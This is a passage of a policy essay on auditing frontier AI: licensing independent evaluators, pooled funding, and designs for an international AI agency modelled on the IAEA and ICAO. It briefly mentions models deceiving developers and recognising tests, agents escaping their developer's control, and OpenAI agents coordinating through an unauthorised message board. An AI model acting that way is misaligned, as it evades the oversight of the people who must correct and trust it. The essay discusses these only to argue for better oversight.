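Licensing could entrench the dominant organisations. A new evaluator may be unable to afford the security, insurance and paperwork, and established firms can help write rules that suit them. California's law requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. In Illinois, according to The X Radio, lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications in response to concerns from several parties, including Anthropic. The companies that would be inspected had some influence over who may inspect them, though neither fact shows that a company got a rule it shouldn't have.

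Licences for narrow kinds of work and grants from the pooled fund would make it easier for new evaluators to enter the field. The FRONTIER Act would also let an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, so a team of five experts in biological weapons could take part without becoming a full audit firm. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that guaranteed demand would draw in engineers, security researchers and auditors and move expertise out of the companies. That seems right, although Freedman has an interest in the argument because he heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs. They also say that talent isn't lacking, which is too optimistic given how few evaluators have assessed a frontier model.

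AI developers also worry about burdens. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal bill. The bill covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so the objection is weaker than it would be if the rules covered every start-up.

Kalkar and colleagues also criticize current laws for concentrating too much on catastrophe. Both the Illinois law and the federal bill define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A hiring system that unfairly rejected 200,000 applicants would fall outside this definition. In Illinois, even losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt, so the break-in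 at Hugging Face might not have qualified. The federal bill drops the requirement of death or injury.

The best argument for a narrow scope is that evaluators are scarce and should start with the worst dangers. Other laws already cover hiring discrimination, but few cover an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. This justifies starting narrowly, but a legislature should set a date for reviewing the scope. Otherwise the field will train people and develop tests only for catastrophes, and nobody will be ready to evaluate ordinary systems such as a hospital's booking agent.

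The most serious objection is that licensing would certify things that nobody can yet measure reliably. No validated test exists for whether a model would deceive its developer, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. An official licence would make an unreliable result look more reliable than it is, and a company could then use that result in court. Brundage and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They acknowledge that the top two aren't yet feasible.

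A licensing authority could print the level on every finding and refuse to license anyone for questions that no method can reliably answer. Even without a reliable way to detect deception by AI models, IVOs can already check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether staff read the warnings from its monitoring system, and whether a thief could copy its model. The authority should license IVOs for these questions first and add harder ones as the methods improve. Courts should give weight to an audit only on the questions it answered.

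The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises the problem that even good rules need an office able to apply them. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, only 180 days to write the licensing rules. A small, rushed office might approve every applicant, and a Commerce Secretary who wanted to protect an American company could obstruct its IVO. A designation body with its own budget and fixed terms for its leaders would be safer.

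### A partial version without a law

A company and its evaluator can copy some of this by contract. The company could pay the full fee for three years into an account it doesn't control, and let a university or another outside body choose the evaluator from a list of qualified applicants. It could set aside a fifth of the money for a second team to repeat tests that the outside body selects. Several companies could also combine such accounts. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provide the initial money for a fund run by an independent nonprofit.

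Companies could still decline to renew a voluntary arrangement, and those with the most to hide might never join. But three years of funding paid in advance would let an evaluator publish a damaging report in the first year and still pay its staff through the third.

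## Founding a global, neutral, nonprofit AI agency

Licensing laws and pooled funds cover only companies that one government can regulate. An evaluator licensed by Illinois has no right to enter a laboratory in Beijing, and in September a White House request kept American models from Britain's institute. An agency that belonged to no single country might avoid both problems. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student at Stanford, proposed one in April 2023.

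### The proposal of April 2023

Marcus and Reuel (2023) called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI in their Economist article *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. They counted 37 new regulations mentioning AI worldwide in a year, with little coordination between them.

They used "global" to mean a common approach in place of this patchwork, so that a company wouldn't have to build a different model for each country. A nonprofit could pay for work that the public needs but companies may have little commercial reason to do. Their example was tools to measure how much misinformation is online and how much of it AI produces.

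They didn't define "neutral", but they probably meant balanced between interests, since they wanted governments, large technology companies, nonprofits, universities and the public to guide and support the agency. An agency that the companies help to guide isn't independent of them. Neutrality can also conflict with openness. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which is known for its neutrality, can visit prisoners of war partly because it reports what it finds to the governments holding them and seldom to the public. An AI agency that got access by being equally discreet would be of little use to anyone outside the companies.

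Most of the work Marcus and Reuel described was research and advice. If an employer gave a chatbot a job candidate's whole file and asked for a verdict, nobody could ensure that the answer was unbiased, so the agency would develop tools for auditing such uses. It would also have experts on call for new developments. They mentioned AutoGPT, a program that let amateurs use unreliable AI systems to control other unreliable ones. Three years later, OpenAI's agents were coordinating through a message board that the company hadn't authorised.

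Marcus and Reuel's proposal left the agency's powers open. They offered two precedents: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspection rights, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which they described as a softer model that advises countries but lets them make their own laws. They didn't suggest a headquarters, a budget or a voting rule.

### What came of it

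The next month, Marcus said he was consulting people at the UN and its cultural agency, UNESCO, about the idea. In Fox News' *AI expert taps UN officials*, he called progress "spectacular" but said the new AI agency would probably need philanthropists to start it. He also wanted ordinary people to have a say in its decisions and had begun collecting their views on Twitter.

That summer he, Reuel and the academic Karen Bakker launched a smaller nonprofit, the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI. In *Jumpstarting AI Governance*, Marcus explained that international agreements can take many years and that shrewd executives might persuade governments to adopt rules that protect big companies. The centre would offer "governance-in-a-box", meaning tools, training and advice for countries without the experts to design their own AI rules. Its first philanthropic partner was Omidyar Network,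 which eBay's founder and his wife set up.

This was a sensible change of plan, because a package of rules doesn't need a treaty. If enough countries adopted the same package, companies would have to take it seriously. But the centre would advise governments rather than inspect companies. The World Economic Forum's undated profile *Gary Marcus* names him as the centre's chief executive, but there is no well-known case of a government adopting the package. By 2024, according to GeekWire, he was citing American agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration as models and mentioning international agencies as a possibility.

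The idea of international oversight was more successful than the organisation. In autumn 2023 Marcus noted with satisfaction that Bengio, Hinton and dozens of others now supported it, along with safety reviews before release. In 2024 a UN advisory body considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. It did propose a scientific panel, which became the UN AI panel.

### Four designs

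Agencies with similar names can have very different powers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares several possible bodies. Five of its 11 authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, and Bengio was one of the other six. The table rearranges the paper's designs by what each body could do.

| Design | Precedent | Main power | Main difficulty |
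|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific body | The UN's climate panel | Publishes an agreed view of the evidence | Political pressure, and little research on future risks |
| Standards body | ICAO | Sets standards and checks whether countries apply them | Standards take years and models change within months |
| Inspectorate | IAEA | Checks data centres and what states declare | States fear for their secrets and suspect rivals of cheating |
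| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Does research with shared staff and equipment | Cost, access to models, and competition for scarce researchers |

Ho and colleagues assign standards and inspections to the same organisation, but governments find standards much easier to accept than inspections. A country can report its own compliance without admitting foreign inspectors. Letting outsiders review its regulator is a bigger step, and letting them inspect its data centres is a much bigger one. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder at each step.

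A joint laboratory would depend less on what companies choose to share. Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017, initially for medical research, because some problems were too complex for one laboratory and not profitable enough for Google or Facebook. For AI safety, the difficulty is cost. Renting a thousandth of the AI computing power the world had at the end of 2025 would cost about $450 million a year, at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, while CERN's yearly budget is under $2 billion.

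In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil argues that the UN would achieve more by working on technical standards and ethics than by building such a laboratory. He also warns against creating an overly broad agency without a specific mandate. The warning is sound, because an agency covering hiring, election lies and runaway AI agents would need many kinds of expertise and would quarrel with its members over every issue.

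Ho and colleagues also considered an organisation that would share advanced AI with countries that can't afford to develop it. Access could be a reward for accepting safety rules. But a body that both distributes AI and inspects it has a reason to find its own products safe. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, as the IAEA still does.

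### Interim and recent proposals

Some proposals would start with a small organisation. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues presented an observatory as a step the world could agree on before it was ready for more serious regulation.

Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, wanted donors to found an agency at once and offer it to the UN within three years. Its 50 to 60 experts, working in one place, would draft a licensing standard that countries could adopt, work on ways to detect harm, and help legislators anywhere write AI laws. Harris and Deb estimated the cost at tens of millions of dollars. At $400,000 per person-year, 55 experts would cost $66 million over three years. At $635,000 per person-year, the cost of a well-equipped technical researcher, they would cost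 about $105 million, so the proposed budget suits a policy office better than a testing laboratory.

Deb was a managing director at Omidyar Network, which also backed Marcus's centre and later gave money to the UN AI panel, so one foundation has supported three attempts at international AI governance. This isn't improper, but it shows how few funders the field has. Harris and Deb say that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical and that the new institution would need checks on its funders' power.

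The most recent proposals focus on specific tasks. At the Security Council in September 2026, according to Xinhua, Bengio asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents had done. An office that receives incident reports needs a secure database and perhaps twenty staff, but one that verifies states' commitments needs inspectors whom rival governments trust.

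China has gone furthest towards founding an actual organisation. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, about 15% of the UN's members.

### What the nuclear agency achieved

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, but the Soviet Union rejected it. President Eisenhower suggested a weaker agency in December 1953. This became the IAEA, which began work in July 1957 with its headquarters in Vienna.

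The IAEA gained most of its inspection duties later, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Military alliances and the cost of a bomb are part of the reason, but inspections also made it much harder to secretly divert material from a declared plant.

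Several conditions made nuclear inspections possible. The two superpowers both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and other governments got something in exchange for accepting inspectors. Inspectors could also weigh and seal uranium. These conditions are weaker for AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, as Ho and colleagues point out, but a finished model fits on a few disks, and no seal would stop someone from copying it.

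The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never required the five countries it recognised as nuclear powers to accept the same inspections as other members. An AI treaty that similarly exempted the United States and China would miss almost every frontier company. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the nuclear treaty. Iraq did, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme that their routine visits had missed. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, later left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors in 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

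### What the aviation agency achieved

ICAO is based in Montreal and has 193 member states. It writes standards for areas such as pilot licensing, air traffic control and accident investigation. A country that can't or won't follow a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline, but since 1999 it has audited how well countries supervise their own aviation.

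Countries enforce the safety standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) by restricting airlines from countries that fall short. In early 2015, an ICAO audit found serious problems with Thailand's oversight of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines that spring. ICAO published a formal warning in June, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand had to recheck its airlines, and ICAO removed the warning in 2017. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could similarly refuse AI from places that fail an international agency's checks.

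This works because an airline has to land somewhere, and because an unsafe airline mostly harms its own passengers and its own country's reputation. AI companies can sell their services in a country without being physically present there, though they still need customers, payments and data centres. An EU ban would matter to OpenAI, but a small country's ban would mainly affect the country itself.

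Politics affects even the oversight of aviation. Taiwan runs one of Asia's busier airports but has no seat at ICAO, because China objects. In January 2020 ICAO blocked Twitter users who criticised this exclusion. In 2025 the ICAO Council held Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, and Russia rejected the finding.

### The founding choices

The founders of an AI agency would have to make at least seven choices, any of which could compromise its neutrality. Suppose they want to employ 192 people, as in the earlier example, at a cost of $122 million a year.

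The agency's founders must first choose whether to create it by treaty or as a charity. A treaty can give staff legal immunity and a right to enter buildings, but governments write it, and they will try to exempt themselves. The US Senate would have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds vote. Donors could found a charity within weeks, but they would also pick its first board, which would probably choose like-minded people. An open call for board members, with an outside committee choosing among the applicants, would weaken the donors' influence at the start, when it is greatest.

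Any host country will have some power over the agency, because it issues the visas and, if the agency is a charity, its courts can order staff to hand over documents. San Francisco would be convenient for visiting companies but hard for many Chinese experts to enter. Shanghai, which China suggested for its own organisation, has the opposite problem. Geneva is more acceptable to both the United States and China, but a neutral city doesn't protect an agency from foreign pressure. In 2025 the United States sanctioned judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which cut them off from American banks and online services. An AI agency that rented its computing from an American company would be even more vulnerable to such sanctions.

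A funder that provides a large share of the agency's budget can threaten it by withholding money. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. If one government paid the same share of this agency's $122 million budget, it could withhold $30.5 million, the money for 48 of the 192 staff. If the charter limited every funder to a tenth, one funder could withhold the money for at most 19. Harris and Deb recall that the United States was withholding over $1 billion in UN dues in 1997, and that Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, offered $1 billion of his own to support the UN's work. A rich donor can make an agency less dependent on governments, but the agency can then come to depend on the donor. Harris and Deb also point out that the Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018 and 2019, second only to the United States.

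Voting is harder to make neutral. If each country has one vote, 97 of the UN's 193 members could outvote the rest even if none of the 97 trains frontier models. If votes depend on computing power, the United States, which has most of it, would win every vote. The founders could require two majorities, one of all members and one of countries with frontier companies. But if only the United States and China were in the second group, a majority would need both, so each would have a veto. It would be better to give states no say in the findings. They could vote on the budget, the director and the list of risks, while the agency's scientists decide what the tests show.

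Staff nationality matters more in AI than in most fields because so many of the experts have worked for American companies. Quotas would broaden the staff, but governments can still reject individuals. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced IAEA inspectors assigned to it. The United States has shown that it can similarly restrict inspectors' access to AI models. Under the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a French or Kenyan inspector use Fable 5. If only Americans can examine American models and only Chinese staff can examine Chinese ones, the agency will in practice be two national institutes. Countries that join should therefore have to accept teams of mixed nationality for every assessment.

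Unequal access to companies can make an honest agency look biased. If four American companies let it read their internal records and no Chinese company does, it will report American failures in detail and almost nothing about Chinese ones. The agency can partly correct this by testing the many Chinese models that anyone can download. It should also state in every comparison how much access it had to each company, and not rank companies it couldn't examine equally.

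The founders also need to decide in advance how the agency will respond when someone refuses to cooperate. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with the same procedure could act against a company in Brazil but not against the leading American and Chinese ones. A fixed response that applied to every company, whatever its nationality, would be fairer. For example, the agency could publish every refusal after 30 days and withdraw the company's certificate. Member countries could agree beforehand not to buy uncertified systems for their hospitals or power grids.

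### Where the United States, China and the EU stand

The United States opposes global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records. He repeated the point at a summit in Delhi, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Security Council this September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, he warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists the administration's reasons, which include burdensome rules and the growing influence of the Chinese Communist Party in international bodies. The administration would prefer other countries to adopt American technology and standards.

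But American policy can change quickly. In March 2024 the United States led a UN resolution on safe AI that attracted more than 120 co-sponsors. Its present opposition also leaves room for narrow agreements. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes a limited deal between them on AI incidents. A global agency could start with AI incidents, the one subject both countries have already found useful to discuss.

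China supports international governance through the UN, and its ambassador told China Daily (2026) that it would consult other countries there on the major questions. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that an October statement, the "Xiong'an Vision", combined UN-centred rules with help for developing countries through open-source AI. Many of those countries have reason to be interested. Mills cites a UN finding that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. But China gives up little by supporting discussions at the UN. It would concede much more by letting foreign inspectors read the internal records of a laboratory in Hangzhou, which it hasn't publicly offered to do.

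The EU supports international discussion but relies on its own AI Act for enforcement. No EU country voted against the UN AI panel's members, and France organised September's Security Council meeting on frontier AI. But in November, the EU joined the United States in objecting to a draft UN resolution on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft passed in committee by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia introduced it with co-sponsors including Belarus and North Korea, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. It would affirm the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, a far weaker measure than creating an agency with inspectors.

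An agency with powers over every frontier company is therefore out of reach for now. Ho and colleagues mention a club of like-minded countries as an alternative, which could agree faster but might find it harder to recruit other countries later. A club that included the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada would represent a large market, so American companies would have a commercial reason to cooperate even if Washington didn't join. China would probably regard the club as a Western body, and would be justified if no developing country had helped write its rules.

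### Free speech, slowness and company money

The Reason Foundation, an American think tank that favours small government, published an early attack on Marcus and Reuel's proposal, *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*. Marcus and Reuel had suggested that the agency could consider how governments might penalise the mass spreading of misinformation. The Reason Foundation replied that any president or king who wanted to silence critics could then cite the agency's experts as the authority on what was false. ICAO's behaviour on Twitter suggests that this fear is reasonable, since even an aviation body tried to suppress a political argument.

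The best response is to keep speech out of the agency's mandate. The agency could study whether a model helps people make biological weapons or escapes its developer's control without ruling on whether anybody's opinion is true. This would give up part of what Marcus and Reuel wanted, but national researchers could still measure misinformation, and no government could claim that a world authority had approved its censorship.

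The Reason Foundation also thought the comparison with the IAEA was wrong, because AI has countless users who can't all sign an agreement or submit to inspections. That is a strong argument against regulating everyone who uses AI, but a much weaker one against an agency that examines only the few companies training frontier models, because their locations are known and they use enormous amounts of electricity. It is harder to decide who represents "society at large". An agency could choose some board members by lottery from a pool of volunteers in many countries, but it would still have to decide who could join the pool.

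Slowness may be a worse problem than censorship. The IAEA was founded 43 months after the speech that proposed it. Leading AI companies each release a model about every two months, or about 21 in that time. Standards bodies are also slow, because they try to satisfy every member. The UN AI panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident shows that an international body can be fast when it needs no government's approval. A global agency should therefore have member states approve general requirements, such as a limit on how often a safeguard may fail, and leave its technical staff free to change the tests every month.

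Marcus and Reuel said no solution would succeed without the companies' cooperation. An agency does need that cooperation, but it can get it without taking the companies' money. Early donors can shape an organisation more than later ones, because the first director hires the first staff, who choose the first tests. The agency could start with money from small governments and foundations without AI investments, and take companies' money only through a compulsory levy or a pooled fund.

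### What a nonprofit could do without a treaty

A nonprofit could do much of the useful work before any government signed anything.

| Task | A nonprofit on its own | What a treaty could add |
|---|---|---|
| Test released models | Yes, with ordinary accounts or downloaded models | Access that a company can't cancel |
| Test internal models | Only under a contract | A legal right of entry |
| Collect incident reports | Only the reports that people choose to send | A duty to report |
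| Set standards | Yes, for anyone who wants to adopt them | A duty to apply them or explain why not |
| Check a government's promises | Only from public evidence, such as satellite pictures | Inspectors, with rules to protect secrets |
| Respond to refusal | Publish it and withhold a certificate | Trade restrictions by member countries |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a nongovernmental body in Geneva, has no power over governments, but world trade rules generally require countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If a nonprofit wrote a good test for AI agents, countries might adopt it into law a few years later. The US government would also accept such a test more easily than a new regulator, especially if American engineers had helped to write it.

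Helping countries without their own AI institute would probably do the most good for the least money. A team of ten could cost about $4 million a year, at $400,000 per person. If a health ministry in Ghana was about to buy an AI system for its clinics, the team could test the system in Twi as well as English and tell the ministry what to demand in the contract. The team could do this without any secrets from OpenAI. Marcus's "governance-in-a-box" was a version of the same idea, and it is still needed.

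The nonprofit would be much weaker in a dispute between governments. Suppose the United States and China each promised to stop training models above a certain size until both had better safeguards. Each would want proof that the other had stopped. The nonprofit could count the cooling towers at a data centre from satellite pictures, but it couldn't tell whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Finding out would take inspectors in the building or monitoring equipment on the chips, and both governments would have to agree to either one. Negotiators have often failed at this stage. Ho and colleagues point out that states never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

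A charity can still prepare for such a treaty by developing the monitoring equipment, letting engineers from both countries try to cheat it, and publishing the results. Its charter can also set the terms for handing its staff and methods to a treaty body, including a ban on government edits to its findings. Harris and Deb wanted their interim institution to plan for its successor in this way. Without such terms, governments could take over the agency's name and reputation without preserving the independence that earned them.
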